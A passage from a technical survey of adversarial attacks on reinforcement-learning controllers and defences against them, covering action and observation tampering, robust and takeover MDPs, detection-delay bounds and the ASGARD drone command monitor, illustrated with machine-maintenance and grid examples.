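| 3 | $s, o, a$ | The action | The system produces a reward $r$ |
| 4 | $s, o, a, r$ | The reward | The system moves to its next state |

At each sub-step, the attacker chooses from a set of allowed replacements. If the set contains only the original value, the attacker cannot interfere there. So when the system is fully observed and the attacker can change only actions, the attacker has one real decision per step, at the third sub-step. At that point it knows the state and the intended action, which are the pair $(s,a)$ of the attack MDP.

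Transitions from one such pair to the next again follow $P^\pi$, and the discount factor of $\gamma^{1/4}$ per sub-step compounds to $\gamma$ over the whole step.

The meta-MDP as defined, however, cannot represent intended-action reward or a penalty for each altered action. The attacker earns nothing until the fourth sub-step, and by then the record contains only the executed action, because the attacker's replacement has overwritten the intended one. Keeping the intended action in the record would fix this but make the set of states somewhat larger.

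The most harmful kind of access depends on the system. McMahan and colleagues tested three kinds in 20-step runs on their partly guarded grid.

| Attack | Controller's total reward |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| Moving the controller to another cell | 0 |
| Falsifying its position | −100 |
| Changing its moves | −160 |

All three attacks kept the controller from its goal. An attacker who changes the controller's moves can keep sending it back into lava. A controller that is moved into lava directly walks straight out again, even though moving it directly sounds like the most powerful attack.

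The attacks rank differently on the machine. Suppose the controller always orders maintenance. If a saboteur degrades the machine before every order, the controller earns 0 at every step. Changing its orders leaves it with 12, if the reward depends on the executed action, and falsifying its readings leaves it with 20. Falsifying its rewards would not affect what happens, because its fixed policy does not use them.

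McMahan and colleagues give another reason for dividing the step, which is that it keeps the attacker's problem linear when the system and the controller's policy are linear. They describe the law for observation attacks as quadratic because it multiplies the controller's probabilities by the system's. In the meta-MDP, each sub-step involves only one of the two.

This argument matters most when the attacker doesn't know the controller's policy. If it does, the undivided law is also linear. Substituting $P(s' \mid s,a) = f(s,a) \cdot m(s')$ gives

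$$P^{\text{obs}}(s' \mid s, s^\dagger) = \Big[\sum_a \pi(a \mid s^\dagger)\, f(s,a)\Big] \cdot m(s').$$

The expression in brackets is a list of features that the attacker can calculate for each true and false state. The list is no longer than $f$, and the controller's policy need not be linear.

An attacker who doesn't know $\pi$ can't calculate the brackets. Suppose it knows only that the policy is linear in five features and the system in eight, and that there are ten actions. The straightforward way to write the undivided law in known quantities uses one feature for every combination of a policy feature, a system feature and an action, or $5 \times 8 \times 10 = 400$. The divided version needs at most nine features. For attacks on actions alone, dividing the step doesn't reduce the number of features in this way, because the attack MDP's features don't involve the controller's policy.

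### Attempts that may fail

In the work of Choi and colleagues, the attacker feeds false data to a self-driving car's models, which is physically closer to an observation attack than to tampering with commands. But several models may process a doctored camera image before the car makes its next manoeuvre, and the attacker doesn't know them well enough to predict the result. Choi and colleagues therefore leave the false images out of their model of the attack and use only the probability $\alpha$ that the attacker achieves its target action.

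If $\alpha$ is 1 for every action, the attacker has complete control, as in an unrestricted attack on the action channel. If $\alpha$ is 0 for some action, no false data can trigger that action. For values in between, the attacker can make an action more likely but cannot rule out the controller's own choice. Unlike in the similar model of Tessler and colleagues, $\alpha$ can differ between states and targets, because some sensors are easier to fool than others.

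The attacker earns 1 whenever the car is in a target state and 0 otherwise, so discounting gives it a reason to get the car there early. Suppose the attacker wants the car to stop. If the designers made the car cautious about hazards, faking a small obstacle may be enough to make it slow down and stop. A car tuned to keep moving may drive around that obstacle, so the attacker would have to fake one that blocks several lanes. The attacker's best choice therefore depends on the controller's policy, even though the attack can override that policy.

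Choi and colleagues present this as work in progress and point out a gap: a failed attempt might cause a third action, neither the one the attacker wanted nor the one the car would have taken. An MDP can include such misses. Let $q(b \mid s, u)$ be the probability that the system receives action $b$ when the attacker tries $u$ in state $s$. The transition law is then

$$P^{q}(s' \mid s, u) = \sum_b q(b \mid s, u)\, P(s' \mid s, b).$$

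Observation attacks also fit the model. The attacker's attempt is a false state $s^\dagger$, and when the true state is $s$, the controller takes action $b$ with probability $q(b \mid s, s^\dagger) = \pi(b \mid s^\dagger)$. Estimating $q$ for a real car is the hard part, because every target in every state needs its own list of probabilities.

Choi and colleagues also note that an attacker may see the actual input, such as the current camera image, before deciding how to alter it. The attacker's chance of success would then depend on that image, so the attacker's state would have to include it, just as the attack MDP's state includes the controller's order.

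The table compares the models when the controller is fixed. In the attack MDP's row, the law gives the system's next state, and the controller then draws its next order from $\pi$.

| Model | What the attacker alters | Attacker's state | Attacker's action | Probability of next system state | Actions it can bring about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack MDP | The controller's order | $(s,a)$ | Executed action $\bar a$ | $P(s' \mid s, \bar a)$ | Any that the per-step limit allows |
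| Observation attack | The controller's reading | $s$ | False state $s^\dagger$ | $\sum_a \pi(a \mid s^\dagger)P(s' \mid s,a)$ | Those the policy takes in an allowed false state |
| Policy Adversary MDP | The controller's reading | $s$ | Direction $u$ or target action | $\sum_a \pi(a \mid h(s,u))P(s' \mid s,a)$ | The same as for an observation attack |
| Adversarial policy | The shared world, through its own moves | $s$ | Its own move $b$ | $\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)T(s' \mid s,a,b)$ | Only those the policy takes in the true state |
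| Meta-MDP | State, reading, order or reward | Record of the current step | Replacement value | One factor for each sub-step | Depends on which replacements are allowed |
| Attempts that may fail | Data fed to the system's models | $s$ | Target action $a^\dagger$ | $\alpha P(s' \mid s,a^\dagger) + (1-\alpha)\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)P(s' \mid s,a)$ | Any target, with probability at least $\alpha$ |

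## What changes when the controller can prepare for tampering?

A designer who expects tampering can look for the policy whose value under its own worst attack is highest:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\phi}\; V^{\phi\circ\pi}(s).$$

For each policy $\pi$, finding the inner minimum means solving a zero-sum attack MDP. Doing this for every policy is impractical for all but the smallest systems. With 100 states and 10 actions, there are $10^{100}$ deterministic stationary policies and infinitely many randomised ones. How much of this search the designer can avoid depends on what each side sees before it moves.

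### When randomising helps the controller

On the action channel, the attacker sees each order before deciding what to send, so the two sides take turns. With executed-action reward, the best value the controller can guarantee satisfies

$$V(s) = \max_{a}\;\min_{\bar a \in \bar A(s,a)}\Big[\,r(s,\bar a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,\bar a)\,V(s')\Big].$$

The right-hand side is again a contraction, so value iteration finds $V$ without checking every policy. The maximum is over single orders because randomising can't raise it. If the controller draws its order at random, the attacker sees the order before picking the worst permitted reply. The controller then gets an average of what the individual orders guarantee, which is never more than the best of them. McMahan and colleagues use this argument to restrict their search to deterministic defences.

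The argument fails if the attacker has to commit before it sees the order. Suppose the plant can send a maintenance order over either of two lines, and the attacker can block one line per step. If the attacker sees which line the order takes, it blocks every order, and the value from the normal state is 12 under executed-action reward. If both sides choose simultaneously, a controller that always uses the same line still gets 12, because the attacker knows the policy. A controller that picks the line by tossing a fair coin gets half of its orders through, even if the attacker knows about the coin, because the attacker can't see how it lands before choosing. Each step with maintenance adds 0.8 compared with a step without it, and the discounted number of steps with maintenance is now 5, so the value rises to $12 + 0.8 \times 5 = 16$.

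If $b$ is the attacker's move, $r(s,a,b)$ the controller's reward and $T$ the transition law for pairs of moves, the equation for simultaneous choices is

$$V(s) = \max_{p}\;\min_{b}\;\sum_a p(a)\Big[\,r(s,a,b) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a,b)\,V(s')\Big],$$

where $p$ is a probability distribution over the controller's actions. Lloyd Shapley introduced games of this kind in *Stochastic Games* (1953) and proved that they have a value, which both sides can secure with stationary policies that may have to be random. Tessler and colleagues rely on a 1970 generalisation of his result, by Maitra and Parthasarathy, that allows continuous actions such as the force a motor applies.

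### Takeovers and blended actions

Tessler and colleagues study two models in which the adversary knows the state but not the action the controller has just drawn. In the one they call the probabilistic action robust MDP, the adversary's action replaces the controller's with probability $\alpha$, as when somebody suddenly pushes a robot. Let $Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) V(s')$. The best guaranteed value then satisfies

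$$V(s) = (1-\alpha)\,\max_{a} Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\min_{b} Q(s,b).$$

The controller and the adversary choose their actions simultaneously, but neither gains by hiding its choice. At each step the system receives only one of the two actions, so the best choice for one side at that step doesn't depend on what the other picks. Tessler and colleagues conclude that at least one optimal policy is deterministic and stationary.

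In the machine example, maintaining is still better than skipping by 0.8 in either state, whatever the value of $\alpha$. Always maintaining therefore remains optimal, with a value of $20 - 8\alpha$ from the normal state, although at $\alpha = 1$ it ties with every other policy. The designer can't improve on the ordinary policy by preparing for takeovers.

Preparation does change the best policy for the machine that breaks permanently after two missed maintenances in a row. Without an attacker, the best policy is to skip every other maintenance. This alternately earns 3 and 2, and is worth $4.8/0.19 = 25.3$ starting from a freshly maintained machine, compared with 20 for maintaining at every step. But after each planned skip, one takeover is enough to destroy the machine.

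| Policy | No takeovers | Worst takeovers, $\alpha = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Skip every other maintenance | 25.3 | 18.0 |
| Maintain at every step | 20 | 19.5 |

The cautious policy is better once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.065. A designer who is unsure whether there is an attacker has to weigh its 1.5-unit advantage at $\alpha = 0.1$ against its 5.3-unit disadvantage when nobody interferes.

In the other model, the noisy action robust MDP, the system receives a weighted average of the two actions, $(1-\alpha)a + \alpha b$. The actions must therefore be numbers or lists of numbers, such as motor commands. Tessler and colleagues compare this kind of tampering to a constant disturbing force, such as the extra weight of a robot that is heavier than its designer assumed.

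Here the controller may have to randomise. Their example has one state, actions between $-1$ and $1$, and a reward equal to the square of the blended action. If the controller always plays 1, the adversary plays $-1$ and reduces the reward to $(1-2\alpha)^2$, which is 0.64 at $\alpha = 0.1$. If the controller plays 1 or $-1$ with equal probability, the adversary doesn't know which way to push. The expected reward is

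$$(1-\alpha)^2 + \alpha^2 b^2,$$

which the adversary minimises by doing nothing ($b = 0$). The controller gets 0.81. (The printed proof has $b$ in place of $b^2$, but the conclusion is right.) An attacker on the action channel would see the draw, push the opposite way each time and bring the reward back to 0.64. Against such an attacker, the blend acts as a per-step limit on tampering, and a deterministic policy is again enough.

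In both models, the designer specifies a single number, $\alpha$. Robust MDPs are more general: they use a set of possible transition laws, and the goal is to find the policy with the best worst case over that set. Tessler and colleagues show that the takeover model is a robust MDP in which $\alpha$ determines this set. They consider this an advantage, but acknowledge that it prevents the designer from describing other kinds of disturbance.

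### Training against an adversary

To solve the takeover model, Tessler and colleagues alternate between updating the controller and updating the adversary. They hold the adversary's policy fixed and find the controller's best policy by solving an ordinary MDP. They then change the adversary's action in each state to the one that looks worst for the controller under the current values. Each round multiplies the error in the values by at most $\gamma$. In a softer version, the adversary moves only a fraction $\eta$ of the way to its new policy, and the factor becomes $1 - \eta + \gamma\eta$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\eta = 0.5$, the guaranteed reduction in the error falls from 10% to 5% per round, but they expect the softer updates to be less sensitive to mistakes in the estimates. Choosing the worst-looking action in each state doesn't work for blended actions, where updating the adversary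 requires solving a small game in every state.

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pinto and colleagues had already trained controllers for simulated robots alongside an adversary that applied disturbing forces to the robots. Their method worked well in practice but had no guarantee of convergence, and it needed a simulator in which the adversary could apply forces. Tessler and colleagues had the adversary disturb the robot's actions instead, and proved convergence for systems small enough to tabulate.

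They then applied the idea to neural networks, using robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator. They tuned their settings on a one-legged hopping robot and reused them on the other robots, with $\alpha = 0.1$ in both models. For takeovers, they updated the controller's network ten times for each update of the adversary's. They compared the results with those of DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous actions.

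In most tasks, both kinds of adversarial training beat DDPG, even when nothing disturbed the robot. But the robustness tests only changed the robot's mass or replaced some of its actions with random ones. Neither is a worst-case attack, so the results are better evidence of general robustness than of robustness to deliberate tampering.

On InvertedPendulum, where the controller has to balance a pole, training against takeovers gave a worse controller than ordinary training. Tessler and colleagues offer two explanations: the settings had come from a different robot, or the adversary was strong enough to stop the controller from ever learning the task. The second would be a problem with training rather than with the max-min policy itself, because a pole that falls within a few steps gives the controller little experience of keeping it upright.

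Another experiment suggests that the adversary also helps by making the controller explore. When the robot gathered its data without interference and the adversary appeared only in the calculations, training against takeovers lost its advantage over DDPG, but training against blended actions kept most of it. Giving the adversary more updates than the controller also made the results worse, although the order of optimisation shouldn't matter in theory for the takeover model. The controller received fewer updates in that test, which may explain the difference.

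Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*, show that a learner preparing for takeovers needs essentially no more experience than an ordinary learner. Their algorithm trains in a simulator and itself inserts an adversarial action with probability $\alpha$. It keeps an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of each action's value, using the optimistic one to choose the controller's actions and the pessimistic one to choose the adversary's. With high probability, the true value of the learned policy under the worst takeovers lies between the two estimates, so their difference bounds how far the policy can be from the best one.

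For a system with $S$ states, $A$ actions and runs of $H$ steps, the number of training runs needed to come within a small error $\varepsilon$ of the best policy grows as

$$\frac{S A H^3}{\varepsilon^2},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. No algorithm can improve on this rate even without an adversary, since ordinary learning is the case $\alpha = 0$. General algorithms for two-player games can also solve the problem, but their bounds are larger by a factor of $A$ or $H^2$, which is 10 or 400 for a system with 10 actions and runs of 20 steps. The saving comes from the structure of the takeover model, in which the two sides' choices don't interact within a step. The result doesn't cover an attacker who can replace every order subject to a per-step limit.

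### Committing to a defence

McMahan and colleagues cover that attacker with a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a policy and the other replies. The controller goes first. Let $V_1^{\pi,\phi}$ be the controller's value and $BR(\pi)$ the set of attacks that are best for the attacker when the controller uses $\pi$. The defence problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\phi \in BR(\pi)} V_1^{\pi,\phi}.$$

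The minimum matters only when several attacks are equally good for the attacker. The designer then assumes the attacker will choose the one that harms the controller most. If the attacker's reward is the negative of the controller's, this is the max-min problem again.

They argue against preparing for one known attack instead. A new attack would defeat that defence. A dishonest attacker might also defeat it by announcing a false plan, so that the controller adopts a policy that helps the real plan succeed.

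To compute the defence, the paper starts with the meta-MDP in which the attacker moves at several points within a step, and adds a move at which the controller can give any order. If the controller sees the true state and the two sides' interests are opposed, this is a zero-sum game in which the players take turns, and an optimal stationary defence can be computed in polynomial time. As with attacks, rewards must take finitely many values if the attacker can alter them. In a run of fixed length, the calculation goes backwards from the last step. For each state, the designer tries every order, finds the attacker's best reply to it, and keeps the order with the best outcome for the controller.

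The problem becomes much harder if the attacker can falsify observations, because finding a defence is then as hard as solving a POMDP. McMahan and colleagues conclude that even an approximately optimal defence is NP-hard to compute, and that restricting both sides to memoryless policies doesn't make it easier. In general, the best defence and the best attack on it both depend on past observations.

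They also claim that the backward calculation finds the best defence in a fixed-length run, whatever the attacker's aims. This seems too strong, because a controller that commits in advance can benefit from making a threat. Suppose the machine starts normal and runs for two steps, with executed-action reward and no discounting. A parts supplier can delete maintenance orders, but only while the machine is normal. The supplier earns 0.5 each time a normal machine receives maintenance and 1 each time a degraded machine goes without.

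The backward calculation starts at the last step, where the controller has no later steps to consider and orders a skip in either state. The supplier therefore deletes any maintenance order at the start, because a degraded machine that gets no maintenance earns it 1 instead of 0.5. The controller's total is $3 + 1 = 4$. Now suppose the controller commits to maintaining a degraded machine at the last step, which would leave it one unit worse off. The supplier no longer gains by deleting the first maintenance order, so it lets the work go ahead, and the controller gets $2 + 3 = 5$ without having to carry out the threat. The backward calculation misses this policy because it picks the best order for each later state separately and ignores how that choice affects the attacker's earlier decisions. Such a threat is useless in a zero-sum problem, where any order that hurts the controller rewards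 the attacker, so the polynomial-time result for opposed interests isn't affected.

### A defence on the grid

McMahan and colleagues tested the method on their 10-by-10 grid. The controller starts in the top-left corner and has 20 steps to reach the bottom-right corner. It earns 1 for each step it enters the goal or stays there. The shortest route takes 18 moves, so it can earn at most 3. The attacker can act only in two unguarded regions, at the top right and the bottom left.

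The undefended policy ignores the attacker, and tampering with its moves reduced its total to −160. The defence still earns 3 under the strongest possible attack.

The undefended policy takes a shortest route that crosses the top-right region. The defence takes another route of the same length that passes between the two regions, so the attacker never has a chance to act.

The controller loses no reward by using this defence, but only because one of the grid's many shortest routes is safe. If the safe route were two moves longer, the controller would reach the goal at the last step and earn 1. If the unguarded cells formed a band between the start and the goal, every route would cross it, and the controller could only choose the least dangerous place to cross. The result also depends on the designer knowing where the attacker can act. McMahan and colleagues note that even an optimal defence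 may do little against too powerful an attacker, and recommend better detection to limit what attackers can do.

### Does a robust policy exist?

In the grid, the policy that ignores the attacker loses 163 units to changed moves, while the defence loses none against the same attacker. This is a counterexample to Russo and Proutiere's suggestion that a robust policy may not exist, which they made because the controller's policy doesn't appear in their upper bound on the loss.

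On the maintenance machine, the best guarantee depends on how the reward works and what the attacker can do. The table compares this guarantee with the one from always maintaining, when the machine starts out normal.

| Reward | Attacker | Most robust policy | Its guarantee | Always maintaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executed-action | No per-step limit | Any | 12 | 12 |
| Intended-action | No per-step limit | Never maintain | 12 | 2 |
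| Executed-action | Can tamper only when normal | Maintain when degraded | 15.8 | 15.8 |
| Executed-action | Takes over with probability 0.1 | Always maintain | 19.2 | 19.2 |

Only the top row supports Russo and Proutiere. They themselves assumed intended-action reward, where the policy makes a large difference. The equation for the best guarantee is then

$$V(s) = \max_{a} r(s,a) + \gamma\,\min_{\bar a} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,\bar a)\,V(s').$$

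The controller's order affects only the immediate reward, because the attacker decides where the system goes next. The most robust policy therefore picks the order with the highest immediate reward in every state. For the machine, this means never paying for maintenance.

When the attacker can tamper only with a normal machine, the controller still decides what happens to a degraded one. Maintaining a degraded machine guarantees the controller 15.8, whatever it orders when the machine is normal, compared with only 12 if it leaves a degraded machine unmaintained.

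Russo and Proutiere's bound is on the loss, which is a poor measure of robustness on its own. With intended-action reward, never maintaining loses nothing to the attacker, but it is worth only 12 when there is no attacker, against 20 for the ordinary policy. A policy that maintains a normal machine but not a degraded one is worth 20 without an attack and 11 with one. If the designer thinks an attacker is present with probability $p$, this policy is worth $20 - 9p$ on average, so it beats never maintaining unless $p$ exceeds 8/9. However, because it never repairs the machine, an attacker who deletes a single order and then leaves reduces its value to 11, whereas always maintaining would still be worth 18.2.

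### How quickly can a defender notice?

If no policy can prevent the harm, the defender can try to shorten it. Russo and Proutiere use a classical result about detecting a change in a random process. Suppose the defender watches the states and the controller's orders and accepts one false alarm every $N$ steps on average. For large $N$, the expected delay between the start of an attack and the alarm is at least about

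$$\frac{\ln N}{I}, \qquad I = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{s'} P^{\phi}(s' \mid s,a)\,\ln\frac{P^{\phi}(s' \mid s,a)}{P(s' \mid s,a)}\Big].$$

Here $I$ is the average evidence per step over the states and orders that occur during the attack. The bound holds even for a defender who knows exactly which attack to look for.

On the original machine, $I$ is infinite because deleting one maintenance order produces a result that would be impossible if the order were carried out. In a modified version, maintenance leaves the machine normal with probability 0.75, and skipping it does so with probability 0.25. The controller always orders maintenance, the reward depends on the intended action, and the defender accepts one false alarm every 10,000 steps.

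| Attack | Evidence per step, $I$ | Least expected delay | Harm per step | Harm before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete every order | 0.549 | 17 steps | 1 | 17 |
| Delete one order in five, at random | 0.025 | 372 steps | 0.2 | 74 |

The attacker who tampers less does more than four times as much undiscounted harm before the defender can expect to notice. When the amount of tampering is small, halving it roughly halves the harm per step but quarters the evidence. A defender who relies on alarms should therefore worry most about patient attackers. Discounting favours the defender, because harm that takes hundreds of steps to build up counts for little when $\gamma = 0.9$.

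This calculation assumes that the defender knows the transition law $P$. A controller trained by trial and error may have learned only how valuable its actions are. In *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Rani and Franceschetti (2026) study what such a controller can detect. Their attacker is stronger than the one in the attack MDP. It takes over the real system and also feeds the controller false states, which it generates from a model of the system that it built by eavesdropping before the attack.

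The controller checks whether what it sees agrees with its estimated action values $\hat Q$. After each step it computes

$$d = \hat Q(s,a) - r - \gamma \max_{b} \hat Q(s',b),$$

and averages the results separately for every pair $(s,a)$. If $\hat Q$ were exact and nobody interfered, every average would tend to zero by the Bellman equation. If $\hat Q$ is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$, the averages settle within $(1+\gamma)\varepsilon$ of zero, so the controller raises an alarm when one of them is further away than that.

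The attacker's model also contains errors, and these push the averages away from zero. Let $\Phi$ be the smallest such push over all pairs. Rani and Franceschetti prove that the test is certain to catch the attack in the long run, without false alarms, if

$$\Phi > 2(1+\gamma)\,\varepsilon.$$

This condition is called an information advantage because the controller has to know its values more accurately than the attacker knows the system. An attacker with a perfect model has $\Phi = 0$ and escapes detection. The condition is stricter than necessary for detecting many attacks, because $\Phi$ is a minimum over all pairs and a single large deviation is enough to trigger the alarm. If the attacker is active for a fraction $\nu$ of the time, $\nu\Phi$ replaces $\Phi$.

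The same test works against pure action tampering, where the states are real but the transition law has changed from $P$ to $P^\phi$. On the noisy machine, deleting an order lowers the chance of a normal machine by 0.5, and a normal machine is worth 2 more than a degraded one. Deleting every order therefore shifts the averages by $0.9 \times 0.5 \times 2 = 0.9$. If the controller's values are accurate to within 0.1, the alarm threshold is 0.19, and the guarantee holds only if the attacker deletes more than 42% of orders. Deleting one in five shifts the averages by 0.18, and errors in the controller's values could mask that shift indefinitely. A defender who knows $P$ would catch this attack after a few hundred steps.

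Both sides can improve by learning for longer. Rani and Franceschetti show that if the attacker eavesdrops for $t_b$ steps, the controller needs a training time proportional to

$$\frac{(1+\gamma)^2}{(1-\gamma)^3}\,t_b.$$

No detection method can do better than growth in proportion to $t_b$, so in this respect a controller without a model is no worse off than one with a model. Simulations of a random walk over 11 positions, with 1,000 trials for each combination of training times, confirmed the straight-line relationship. But those tests used a discount factor of only 0.4, which makes the fraction about 9. At 0.9 the fraction is about 3,600, so a controller that gives substantial weight to distant rewards may need far more experience than its attacker.

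Randomising can help the controller even when it doesn't raise the controller's reward. Rani and Franceschetti describe earlier defences against an attacker who records normal sensor readings and replays them during an attack. In these defences, the controller adds a small random signal to its commands, which affects genuine readings but not recorded ones.

### Correcting commands in flight

An alarm is of limited use to a drone that will crash within seconds. ASGARD, the drone defence that Salehi and Pattabiraman describe, tries to repair commands without first deciding whether an attack is under way. A small neural network called the monitor sits between the control policy and the motors. At every step, it receives a command that may be corrupt and outputs an estimate of the policy's original command.

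The monitor learns in two stages. In the first, a "teacher" version has information that no real drone would have, such as which command is being altered, by how much and for how long. It practises on a mixture of normal and attacked flights until it passes good commands through and repairs bad ones. In the second stage, a "student" version, which is the one used in flight, learns to imitate the teacher using only the drone's last 80 physical states and its recent commands. The student also uses the policy's prediction, made from the same history, of where the drone should be after the next step.

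Salehi and Pattabiraman compared ASGARD with an ordinary learned controller and with ARMOR, a controller trained to withstand false sensor readings. The attacks added a bias to one of the four commands for up to 90 to 150 seconds, or a smaller bias to all four for up to 60 seconds. Each cell shows the share of missions completed, with the share that crashed in brackets.

| Command under attack | Ordinary controller | ARMOR | ASGARD |
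|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 18% (69%) | 25% (57%) | 95% (0%) |
| Roll | 19% (80%) | 23% (75%) | 94% (0%) |
| Thrust | 61% (3%) | 68% (0%) | 97% (0%) |
| Gain | 64% (35%) | 85% (14%) | 94% (0%) |
| All four | 0% (100%) | 0% (100%) | 67% (10%) |

ARMOR does only a little better than the ordinary controller in most of these tests. It protects the policy's inputs, and here the inputs are genuine.

ASGARD also worked against attacks that weren't in its training, though less reliably. After training only on pitch attacks, it completed 77% of missions on average when the attacker altered one of the other three commands. After training only on gain attacks, it completed 81% under roll attacks and 96% under thrust attacks, but 44% under pitch attacks. When the bias on the roll command grew slowly, ASGARD completed every mission and ARMOR completed none.

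All the tests took place in simulation with a single model of drone. The monitor sits in read-only memory, but an attacker who could overwrite its corrected commands on their way to the motors would bypass it. Salehi and Pattabiraman claim only that the monitor's position shortens the time available for tampering.

None of the attacks was designed to defeat the monitor. Once ASGARD is installed, the policy and the monitor together form a new fixed controller, and an attacker could train against it as others have trained against undefended controllers. This is still an attack MDP, but the monitor has a memory, so the attacker's state would have to include the drone's last 80 states and its recent commands. A trained attacker might find a sequence of biases that the monitor corrects badly, so the completion rates in the table are upper limits on ASGARD's completion rate against the worst attack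 of this kind.
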